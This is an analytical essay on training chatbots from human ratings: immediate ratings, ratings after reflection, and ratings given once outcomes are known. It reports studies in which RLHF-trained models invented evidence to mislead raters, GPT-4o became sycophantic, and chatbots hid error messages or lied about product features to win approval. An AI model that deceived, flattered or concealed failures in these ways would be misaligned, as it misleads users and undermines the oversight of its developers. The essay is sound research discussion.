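Training barely made the models more correct, but people approved of their answers more often. To calculate the share of wrong answers that raters accepted, the researchers used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in that share doesn't come from a different mix of questions. In the first row, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

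The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In one case, a model made up economic statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. Faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. The raters spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't trying less hard.

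Rushed raters are only part of the explanation. The people whose judgements shaped the reward model in the first row had no time limit, but the model trained on it still became better at misleading the timed raters. Extra time may still help, because a reward model copies human judgement imperfectly and training can exploit its flaws. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

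The experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by today's standards, so the exact figures may not apply to current chatbots. But it shows that waiting has a limit, whatever the model's age. If a rater misses an error in a program, m is already low when they read it, and waiting a week won't raise it. The rater has to run the program on an input that makes it fail, or learn about the error some other way.

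### Thumbs-up ratings in real conversations

Outside experiments, ratings often come from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined how users of Anthropic's Claude rated conversations that could undermine their own judgement. The researchers call this risk "disempowerment potential" and divide it into three kinds:

- **Reality distortion:** the AI could give the user a false picture of the world, for example by confirming that colleagues are spying on them.
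- **Value judgement distortion:** the user leaves moral judgements to the AI, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a breakup message exactly as the AI wrote it.

To measure how common these conversations are, the researchers analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A smaller Claude model filtered out conversations with no apparent risk, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". According to Anthropic, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgement distortion, and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Mild potential was more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind.

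The ratings come from a different sample of 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had chosen to rate. Overall, 79.8% received a thumbs-up. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations with a moderate or severe level received a thumbs-up more often than average.

The researchers also looked for signs in the conversation that the potential harm had happened. For example, some users returned to say that they regretted sending a message Claude wrote. The share of thumbs-up ratings was substantially below average where there were signs of actual value judgement or action distortion, but still above average where users had adopted false beliefs and often acted on them.

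An outcome rating, given after the user has seen what followed, can correct an immediate rating only if the user recognises the outcome as a failure. A user may like a message when Claude writes it and dislike it after the recipient reacts badly. But a user who becomes convinced of a conspiracy and ends a friendship over it may see no bad outcome, because they believe the friend was part of the conspiracy.

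The evidence for this interpretation is weaker than it appears, because the study compared conversations in which users expressed regret with other people's conversations, rather than asking the same person to rate the same conversation twice. Claude was also instructed to look for regret about following the AI's advice as a sign of action distortion, so low ratings were partly built into the definition. For false beliefs, the definition may have favored high ratings, because the signs that users had adopted them included grateful remarks, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes.

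Sharma and colleagues could also detect regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation. They couldn't learn the outcome if someone sent a disastrous message and never returned to the chat, so the study can't show how often people later change their minds about advice they liked.

Conversations with disempowerment potential may also have received higher ratings because more of them took place in later months, when ratings were higher overall. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and these conversations also became more common, especially after May 2025. The researchers compared their ratings with one average for the whole period. A comparison within each month would show how much of the difference remains.

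Topic seems a less likely explanation, because the researchers found similar patterns across subjects. But many of these conversations were very long, and people who dislike an AI's answers may leave before the fiftieth answer. The classification is also imperfect. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a one-level difference can move a conversation from "mild" to "moderate" and into the group that the researchers compared with the average.

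Even if users do prefer these conversations, persuasion may not be the reason. The most common form of reality distortion was Claude agreeing with something the user already believed. Agreement can feel good without changing a belief, so knowing that AI-induced belief changes fade may not help us much in predicting how these ratings would change.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favor answers that undermine a user's judgement. They used Claude to generate 360 conversations designed to draw such answers from a chatbot, and collected 32 possible replies to each. Choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest barely changed the share that undermined the user's judgement. This reward model had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a company used thumbs-up ratings alone.

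One example shows why disempowerment potential isn't the same as low quality. An overwhelmed user with a report due that afternoon hadn't eaten by 1 pm and asked the AI to decide what they should do. One reply told them to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other also suggested eating first but left the decision to the user. The reward model gave the directive reply 0.84 and the other −0.14. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, about 73% of raters would prefer the directive reply. Those raters might be right, since the user was tired and hungry and had asked for a clear answer.

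### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also encouraged anger and impulsive actions. On 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to its training signals. It considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it concluded that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

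Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests of the model's behavior also generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The model's behavior felt slightly off to some expert testers. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision.

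This account shows that early approval can mislead a developer, but it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. It called its explanation an early assessment and reported no results for the update without the rating signal.

OpenAI's experience is also weak evidence for delaying ratings. OpenAI recognised the problem after two days of monitoring, but it doesn't say that people who had liked an answer on Friday disliked it by Sunday. Many more people had used the model by then, and they may have noticed problems that the small test group had missed. The expert testers had doubts before the release, so asking different people may have been as useful as asking later.

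OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That could help if users come to regret following bad advice. It would help less when a chatbot has convinced someone of something false, because that person may stay satisfied for as long as they believe it.

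## Ratings after reflection

A company that distrusts quick approval can ask people to reflect before they rate an answer. It could wait before asking for the rating, have people think longer about the same answer, or give them something new to read, such as a fact-check or the opposing case. With all three methods, people rate the answer before anyone knows how the advice turned out.

In the earlier boiler example, the more confident answer recommends a new boiler that costs £2,400, and claims that it will save £300 a year and pay for itself in three years. If the homeowner waits a week before rating this answer, the effect of its confident tone may have worn off, but she may also have forgotten the figures. If she spends another ten minutes on the answer, she may divide 2,400 by 300 and notice that the boiler would take eight years to pay for itself. But if the true saving is only £150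 a year, she can't discover that by rereading the answer, though a fact-check could reveal it.

In the earlier formula, extra thought can raise m, the rater's knowledge of the answer's quality, if she notices a flaw. It can also push R, the remaining share of the persuasion, above 1 if she thinks of more reasons to agree. New material, such as a fact-check, can raise m further by adding facts the answer left out, but it can also mislead her because it has a persuasion lift of its own.

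### Approval after long consideration

In *Abstract approval-direction*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposes building AI agents that pick the action their human operator would rate most highly "upon reflection". Developers would not have to define which outcomes the agent should pursue, as long as they had a person who could tell a good action from a bad one given time to consider it.

The operator doesn't have to reflect on every action, because the agent predicts the rating she would give after reflecting, much as a reward model predicts raters' choices. A chatbot developer could do something similar by collecting slow, careful ratings of a few thousand answers and training a reward model on those instead of quick thumbs-up ratings.

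Christiano acknowledges that the proposal needs a formal definition of "upon reflection". The homeowner might rate the boiler advice differently after a week, after ten minutes of arithmetic and after a fact-check, so models trained on these different ratings could behave differently. Longer reflection can also be worse, because after years of thought a person may care about different things, and her verdict may no longer match what she wants today. A few hours of ordinary thinking would carry less of that risk.

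Approval after reflection is also limited by what the person can understand. If an agent describes a bad plan persuasively, its operator may still approve the plan after thinking for an hour, because she has only the description to judge it by.

### Impulsive and considered preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give a different reason to distrust quick reactions, which is that people sometimes act against their own preferences. A guest at a party may eat most of a bowl of potato chips while hoping that someone will take the bowl away. A host who judges by how much the guest ate will refill it.

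Their mathematical model divides a social media user into an impulsive self and a considered self. When a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay, weighing the value of further posts against whatever else the user could be doing. If the considered self made every decision, longer sessions would mean happier users. Because the impulsive self can also keep users on the site, a company that tries to please them by showing them whatever keeps them there may make them worse off.

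For example, suppose a user wants to watch three videos. Each is worth 2 units to her and takes up time worth 1 unit, so after the third she is 3 units better off. If she then impulsively watches five more that she gets nothing from, she loses 5 units and ends up 2 units worse off than if she had watched none. The company sees that she watched eight videos instead of three and may conclude that she enjoyed this session more.

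Kleinberg and colleagues treat a person's considered preferences as their real ones. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up on impulse, as they might reach for another chip, a later rating should be closer to what they want. But Kleinberg and colleagues also note that a host can safely refill a bowl of salad. Similarly, users like some answers both at first and on reflection, so a developer who ignored all quick approval would lose useful information about good answers.

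This argument works better for flattery than for persuasion. In the model, the considered self knows roughly what the content is worth but loses control of the decision. But if a homeowner has been persuaded that the boiler will save £300 a year, her considered self believes it too.

Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and in some cases happier, as evidence that people can use a product without it improving their well-being. But these participants had tried going without social media, so their reports are closer to outcome ratings than to reflective ones. They don't show that users would have reached the same view just by thinking about it.

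### How often people change their own ratings

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the closest measurement for AI answers. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. A model had written both answers, one with access to personal information about the participant and one without. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, this gap could be due to chance.

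That is a lot of change for three days, but inconsistent choices could explain it even if reflection changed no one's mind. If raters' preferences never changed, but they picked the answer they preferred only 80% of the time because the choice was close or they weren't paying attention, they would make the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the same as the observed rate. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that carelessness, distraction and tiredness can affect repeated labels.

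People who label texts for research are about as inconsistent. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar et al., 2023) asked 16 people to do four labeling tasks twice, two weeks apart. They gave the same label 74.2% of the time, only slightly more often than two different people agreed (66.7%). Agreement with their own earlier labels was lowest, at 69.2%, when they judged whether a text was positive, negative or objective. The study deliberately used texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and easier texts would probably produce more stable labels.

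Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, found almost the same rate for hate speech. Their 22 bilingual annotators judged texts in English and German twice, two to eight weeks apart, and gave the same label 74.5% of the time. Agreement was no lower when the text was in the other language the second time.

Much of this change looks like noise. The most common label for each hate speech text stayed the same 88% of the time, which means many of the individual changes canceled out. If opinions were steadily drifting, agreement should have kept falling, but it didn't clearly do so after the first two weeks. There were few data points for longer gaps, though, and *Consistency is Key* cites a study of a different task in which agreement kept falling between one week and one month.

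If a persuasion lift faded, ratings would move in one direction, but the rate of self-agreement doesn't show the direction of changes. Say that 60 of 100 raters first prefer the more persuasive of two answers, and 32 of the 100 later change their choice, so self-agreement is 68%. If 16 switch in each direction, 60 still prefer the persuasive answer. If 24 switch away from it and 8 switch to it, only 44 do.

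How stable ratings are also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. No repeated rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. This is reassuring for similarity judgements, but on a preference scale, a one-point move can turn a slight preference into a tie.

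Judgements that need more interpretation may be less stable. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's role in the story. The expert did this three times, five weeks to ten months apart. Agreement between rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the expert had invented them. One reader's results are only an illustration, but asking whether an answer contains a mistake may give steadier ratings than asking whether it is helpful.

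A changed rating could also be a better one. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and their first scores for a set of 250 texts hardly agreed. When two annotators scored this set again, their new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, higher than the correlation between each annotator's new and first scores (0.58 and 0.42). The second look may have brought both closer to a sensible answer, but the researchers appear to have chosen the texts partly because the first scores were far apart. Texts chosen this way tend to include many that were scored wrongly by a one-off mistake, so agreement would probably have risen on a second try even if nobody had thought harder.

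### When more thought makes a rating worse

Thinking longer can also strengthen a first impression. Abraham Tesser found in the 1970s that people's attitudes can become more extreme when they think about something without learning anything new. In one experiment, participants encountered a partner who seemed likeable or unpleasant. Those who then had time to think about the partner came to feel more strongly in the direction they already leaned than those who did a distracting task. Tesser thought this happened because people tend to come up with thoughts that fit their existing attitude.

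A rater who likes a confident answer could do the same. In the earlier boiler example, the confident answer scored 7.0 on reading and the sounder one scored 6.5. If extra thought raised R to 1.2 and revealed no flaws, the scores would move further apart, to 7.4 and 6.6. Asking raters to look for mistakes might work better than asking them to think it over, because it directs their attention to flaws they could have missed.

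People may also defend a rating because they have already given it. A homeowner who praised an AI's boiler advice on Monday might feel inconsistent criticizing it on Thursday, so she might repeat her rating or look for reasons to justify it. Persuasion would then seem to last longer than it does. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* hid the first rating from raters, but this only helps if they no longer remember it.

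Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning each person to rate once, either immediately or later. Nobody then has an earlier rating to defend, and the difference between the groups' average ratings shows the effect of the delay, including any forgetting.

### What a fact-check can add

New material can change beliefs much faster than time does. When Costello and colleagues corrected people who had just heard false arguments for a conspiracy theory, belief in the theory fell below its starting level within the same session. By contrast, the effect on British political attitudes took a month to shrink by about 60%. These were different kinds of belief, so the comparison is rough. The correction also told people that the AI may have used false information, so some may have changed their minds because they stopped trusting the AI rather than because of the new facts.

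Corrections also seem better than waiting at removing false beliefs while keeping true ones. In the last of their four experiments, Costello and colleagues found that the effect of arguments against a conspiracy theory survived a correction, while the effect of arguments for one did not. With waiting alone, true beliefs can fade while false ones last.

That selectivity depends on the quality of the correction. A mistaken fact-check, or a persuasive case against good advice, could lower a rating that should have stayed high. Even an accurate fact-check can't cover everything that matters to the homeowner, such as whether the new boiler will break down in its first winter.

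It's also unclear whether ratings of an AI would change as much as beliefs do. Costello and colleagues asked participants to rate the AI only before the correction. In the first experiment, people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory gave the AI 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.14 among those who heard the case against one. Their trust in AI also rose more, but both groups rated the AI as about equally unbiased. Repeating these questions after the correction would have shown whether people think less of an AI once they learn that it misled them.

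None of these studies compared immediate and reflective ratings of a persuasive AI answer, so the evidence for waiting is indirect. A direct test could use pairs of answers in which experts have already found the more convincing answer to be worse. Researchers would randomly assign people to choose between the answers immediately, after three days, after ten minutes of extra thought, or after reading a fact-check. If 60% of the people who chose immediately preferred the worse answer, the study would need about 390 people per group, each judging one pair, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 50% in another group.

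## Ratings after the outcome is known

A year of gas bills would show the homeowner how much her new boiler saves. But a developer can't wait a year for every rating, and raters would have to live with bad advice to find out it was bad. Liang and colleagues, who ran the simulated shop, avoid both problems with Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), in which a model generates a plausible outcome and the rater sees it before rating the advice.

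### How hindsight simulation works

In the shop, training works as follows:

1. A customer with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see all their features, but the customer can't.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, simulates the result. For example, the customer learns that the television doesn't have 8K.
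4. An evaluator compares two such visits, including how they turned out, and picks the better one.
5. An algorithm such as PPO or DPO trains the chatbot to give more answers like those in the preferred visits.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the simulated outcome. In the main experiments, one model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the feedback. The chatbots being trained were smaller Llama models.

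Liang and colleagues scored how well each customer did. Leaving without buying scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,500 when the cheapest suitable option was $1,000 scored 0.67. The researchers call the average score true utility.

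One chatbot trained with PPO on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71, meaning its customers would have done better to leave without buying anything. Training with simulated outcomes lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18.

### Why false hopes stop paying off

Liang and colleagues explain the improvement by distinguishing two ways to value a conversation. Its foresight value is the utility the user expects, given what they believe after talking with the AI. Its hindsight value is the utility that a world model expects, and the world model doesn't see what the AI told the user. In simplified form:

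foresight value = average utility, weighted by the user's beliefs

hindsight value = average utility, weighted by the world model's predictions

Suppose a customer is considering a television that has a 10% chance of supporting 8K, according to the world model. Buying it is worth 1 if it supports 8K and −1 if it doesn't. The chatbot can say that 8K support is unlikely or claim that the television has it.

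| Chatbot's answer | Customer's belief in 8K | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K is unlikely | 10% | Doesn't buy | 0 | 0 |
| It has 8K | 90% | Buys | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |

The false claim gains 0.8 points if the evaluator judges by foresight value. It loses 0.8 points under hindsight value, because it changes what the customer believes and buys but not the world model's estimate of 10%. The chatbot can still earn a better rating by steering her towards a suitable television, as good advice should.

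A mistaken world model can still reward bad advice. If it estimated a 60% chance of 8K, buying would have a hindsight value of 0.2, and training would favor the claim that sells the television. The chatbot couldn't raise that estimate by exaggerating, but it could learn to recommend whatever the world model overrates. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) warns that AI agents can exploit such flaws, and recommends regular checks against real records and human evaluations.

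Liang and colleagues tested a weaker world model by using the chatbot's own small model to simulate outcomes. True utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback. But simulating whether a television has 8K is easier than simulating how long a boiler will last.

The definitions also assume that the conversation doesn't change what the user wants. If a chatbot convinces the customer that she never needed 8K, she may be satisfied with a cheaper television even after she learns exactly what she bought. The chatbot's argument could be good advice or a sales trick, and the outcome alone wouldn't show which.

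### The test with human shoppers

To see whether these results held for people, Liang and colleagues tested ten shopping scenarios with 200 people recruited online. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with simulated outcomes. Participants asked about the products, received answers the chatbot had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

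| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Immediate ratings hardly differed between the chatbots, though one served customers much better. Ratings given once the outcome was known differed by more than a point. After immediate-feedback training, ratings dropped by an average of 1.09 points, but the drop was probably larger for buyers, because people who didn't buy learned nothing new before rating again.

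Customers who gave higher immediate ratings to the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes did tend to do better, though the researchers found no significant relationship for the one trained on immediate feedback. This fits Goodhart's law, since immediate ratings were a worse guide to outcomes for the chatbot that had been trained to raise them.

The test doesn't show what happens when people wait for a real outcome. Participants gave both ratings in one session, so they had no time to forget the advice, and the researchers had assigned them their requirements. Participants also tested only the finished chatbots, which had been trained on feedback from a language model, so we don't know whether people's own outcome ratings would have trained an equally good chatbot.

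No one seems to have independently replicated the human study yet. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF systematically makes models more indifferent to the truth, but it reuses the chatbots that Liang and colleagues had trained, so it doesn't test whether repeating the training would produce the same result. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulated users for AI agents to practice with and tests the agents on a panel of nine simulated users. It leaves open whether the agents' gains carry over to people, and it doesn't measure users' trust, autonomy or long-term welfare.

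### Personal advice two to three weeks later

The best evidence on real outcomes comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later.

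Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, because GPT-4o gave them tips about hobbies, too. People who had followed the advice gave a rating about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't when asked whether it had made them feel better. A company that looked only at these ratings might conclude that following the advice had helped.

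That conclusion is doubtful because people in the control group who followed their tips about hobbies also rated them about a point higher, so the difference wasn't specific to personal advice. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one measure of well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, relative to their starting levels. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with an uncertainty range from −0.07 to 0.04.

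People who followed the advice reported larger improvements in well-being than those who didn't, but this was also true in the control group. Someone who is ready to make a change may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better two weeks later. Luettgau and colleagues couldn't randomly assign people to follow the advice, and relied on participants' own reports of whether they had followed it.

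The advice may still have been useful. Many of the problems were minor, and someone who rewrites their CV may get an interview without feeling any happier three weeks later. The study provides little evidence about the outcomes of bad advice, because Luettgau and colleagues filtered out potentially harmful answers. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one.

People who rate an AI output after the outcome is known can see what happened but not what would have happened otherwise. If a mild winter lowers the homeowner's gas bill, she may credit the boiler. Comparison with a randomised control group can reveal this mistake, but an individual user has no control group.

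High immediate ratings can also accompany a lasting benefit. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had one session with a chatbot designed to change how they thought about their breakup rated their willingness to recommend it at 7.92 out of 10, compared with 5.80 among people who only completed a survey in an app. The study reports a sustained reduction in distress, with a follow-up after seven days.

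Both surveys also asked about moments of sudden insight. Right after the session, 61.7% of the chatbot group reported one, compared with 19.3% of the control group. A week later, the figures among those who responded were 55.7% and 22.8%, so about 78% of the gap remained. This isn't a strict measure of retention, because the two surveys may not have covered the same people. Still, a developer who discounted every enthusiastic first reaction could penalise a chatbot like this one.

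### Costs that users may not notice

Some outcomes don't appear in ratings because users never connect them with the AI. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), participants judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web, judged them again, and judged new items without help. They did this three times over four weeks.

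With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points. But on new items that people judged alone, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session. Accuracy on fake items fell by roughly 26 points, while accuracy on real items stayed about the same.

Someone rating the chatbot right after using it would have good reason to be pleased, since it had just helped them get the answers right. Their later performance might justify a lower rating, but they could only take it into account if they knew about it. Rani and colleagues report that 18 of the 67 participants started out skeptical and came to trust the AI, often saying it had taught them to spot false information. Participants' average accuracy without help fell during the same period, although the paper doesn't show that it fell for these 18 in particular.

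The study is weak evidence that the chatbot caused the decline. It describes no comparison group that judged news for four weeks without AI, so boredom or harder items could also explain the decline. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out, and the researchers excluded ten more for failing attention checks. The researchers measured the trend only on items people judged after the chat. Participants had also judged other items alone before the chat, and those judgements could have shown whether people were losing skill or were just tired by the end of a session.

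One exploratory result suggests that the time of measurement could change which chatbot looks better. Guiding questions from the AI correlated with lower accuracy on fake items during the chat (−0.18) but higher accuracy afterwards, when people worked alone (0.29). A developer might remove these questions after measuring only immediate accuracy, but add more after measuring later accuracy. However, the correlations seem to come from only 48 cases, which would give each a margin of error of almost 0.3, and the researchers didn't assign the questions at random.

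An AI may also affect parts of life that ratings don't cover. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 Americans to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic AI made human interaction less satisfying over time. A user who finds friends more tiring after three weeks with a sycophantic AI may blame the friends and rate the AI even higher.

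### Luck and hindsight

A good decision can turn out badly, so a user who sees the outcome and knows which advice led to it can still misjudge that advice. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information that the decision maker had, so the result shouldn't have changed their view of that person's thinking. They still judged decisions more favorably when the results were good, a tendency called outcome bias.

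The first of their experiments had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people under a preregistered plan and found the bias in the same direction (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

With AI advice, though, a user can learn something new about the advice's quality from a bad outcome. A buyer who discovers that her television lacks 8K also learns that the chatbot told her something false. Lowering her rating is reasonable because the chatbot had access to the right answer. It would be outcome bias if the chatbot had honestly said that the resolution was unknown, and she had bought the television anyway and then lowered her rating because it lacked 8K.

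Luck matters less when a developer collects many ratings. Suppose advice A works for 70% of people and advice B for 50%. If one person tries each, there is a 15% chance that B works and A fails, which would make B look better. If 100 people try each, B will almost never have more successes. A world model can make it easier to collect many ratings by simulating many outcomes of the same decision.

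Averaging ratings doesn't remove the effect of luck if everyone has the same luck. If a chatbot tells thousands of people to put their emergency savings into shares and the market rises that year, nearly all of them will be pleased. The advice was still reckless for anyone who might have needed the money during a crash, and more ratings from the same year wouldn't show this.

Hindsight bias is a related problem. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was easier to predict than it was. A homeowner whose boiler breaks down may feel that the chatbot should have predicted it, even if that boiler model had a good safety record. Hindsight can also make good advice seem less valuable, because a correct warning looks obvious afterwards. Asking the homeowner about facts, such as whether the boiler broke down and what the repair cost, would leave less room for either bias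 than asking her how good the advice was.

People also struggle to assign blame when several sources contributed to a decision. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) had people play six games with recommendations from different AI advisers and rate their trust in each adviser after every game. The study reports that people attribute errors in a biased way when feedback comes late. A rating collected weeks later could be biased in the same way, because by then the user may also have asked a friend, a salesperson and another chatbot.

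Regret doesn't always depend on the outcome. Some of the Claude users who regretted sending an AI-written message felt that the words weren't their own, and Sharma and colleagues quote remarks such as "it wasn't me". Such a user might regret the message even if the recipient liked it. An outcome rating can capture this kind of regret, which wouldn't show up in a record of whether the message got a friendly reply.

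### Outcomes the AI can hide

How much of the outcome a user can see limits how accurate her rating can be. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies what RLHF teaches a model when raters see only part of what happened. In one example, an AI assistant tries to install software and fails. It can leave the error message where the user will see it, or redirect the message so it never appears. If the user sees no error, she can't tell whether the assistant left her computer untouched or hid a failed installation.

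Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to her and an untouched computer is worth 0. If she sees the error, she values the result at −5. If she doesn't, and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, she values it at 0.2 × (−5) = −1. Hiding the error improves the assistant's rating by 4 points, although the computer is in the same state either way.

Lang and colleagues call this gap between apparent and true value the overestimation error. They call it deceptive inflation when training leads an AI to increase this error. An AI can also waste effort making its good work more visible, for example by filling the log with unnecessary detail, which they call overjustification. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, an AI that gets the best possible ratings without giving the best possible results must show at least one of these two behaviors.

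Developers can sometimes correct for this if they know what the rater believes when she sees each log, by working out from her ratings how much she values each result. In other cases, different sets of values fit her ratings equally well, and more ratings of the same kind won't show which set is right. The correction is especially difficult for persuasive AI, because a conversation can change the beliefs that the developer needs to know.

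Lang and colleagues also mention, but don't analyse, a more speculative case in which an AI managing someone's investments falsely reports that they are growing. If the client relies on those reports when she rates the AI a year later, she is still judging only what it tells her. To rate the actual outcome, she would need a source that the AI doesn't control, such as a bank statement. Even then, a user who still believes something false may not recognise a bad outcome.

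### Harms too late or too serious to wait for

Some outcomes come too late to be useful for a rating. A parent who decides against the HPV vaccine after talking with a chatbot may not see the consequences for decades, and by then the developer will have replaced the model many times. Liang and colleagues give a formula for the most that a rating can miss if the rater sees only the first N steps after a decision:

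largest possible error = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the best and worst results possible in a single step, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. Suppose a step is one day and results range from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, later days count for little, and a rating given after 30 days can miss at most 0.4 of a possible 10 points. With γ = 0.99, later days count for much more, and the rating can miss up to 73 of a possible 100. A month of hindsight may therefore be enough to judge a restaurant recommendation but not a career change.

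Developers can shorten the wait by using past events whose outcomes they already know. *ReLiveGym* (2026) has AI agents work through weeks of replayed events. After each simulated day, one version of the agent receives a record of its commitments, how they turned out, and statistics such as how many false alarms it raised. Replaying past events works well for predictions, because they can be checked without changing what happened. It is less useful for advice, since a record of a homeowner who replaced her boiler doesn't show what would have happened if she had repaired it.

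Outcome ratings can miss rare disasters even when the disasters happen quickly. If a piece of financial advice slightly benefits 999 people in every 1,000 but ruins the other one, there is a 61% chance that 500 outcome ratings won't include anyone who was ruined. The advice would then look better than a cautious alternative. Simulation could add the missing disaster, but *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* lists rare, high-stakes failures among what remains difficult to model.

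For some advice, waiting for the outcome would be wrong even if it produced a perfect rating. If a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to stay at home, a doctor can recognise the mistake by reading the answer. An outcome rating would come only after the person had taken the risk, and only survivors could give one.

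## Combining early and late ratings

A developer can collect thousands of immediate ratings in a day, but a two-month follow-up takes two months no matter how many people answer it. Training often runs in several rounds of rating and updating, so a delay in each round adds up. If each round included a two-week delay, five rounds would add ten weeks.

Models also go out of date quickly. In *GPT-4 led in ECI far longer than any other model* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI tracked which model scored highest on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests of AI ability. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The 17 models that took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 held it for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, about six new models would take the lead during a ten-month follow-up like the one on British policy issues.

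Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so a stricter rule would make some of these leads longer. People also keep using a model after a rival overtakes it. But ratings made after ten months would come too late to train the model being rated, and could only help train a later one.

### Correcting quick ratings with a late sample

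A developer doesn't have to choose one time for all ratings. Everyone can rate an answer on reading, and a random sample of them can rate it again later. The average change in the sample then corrects the average of all the immediate ratings:

corrected mean = mean of all immediate ratings + mean of (late − immediate) in the sample

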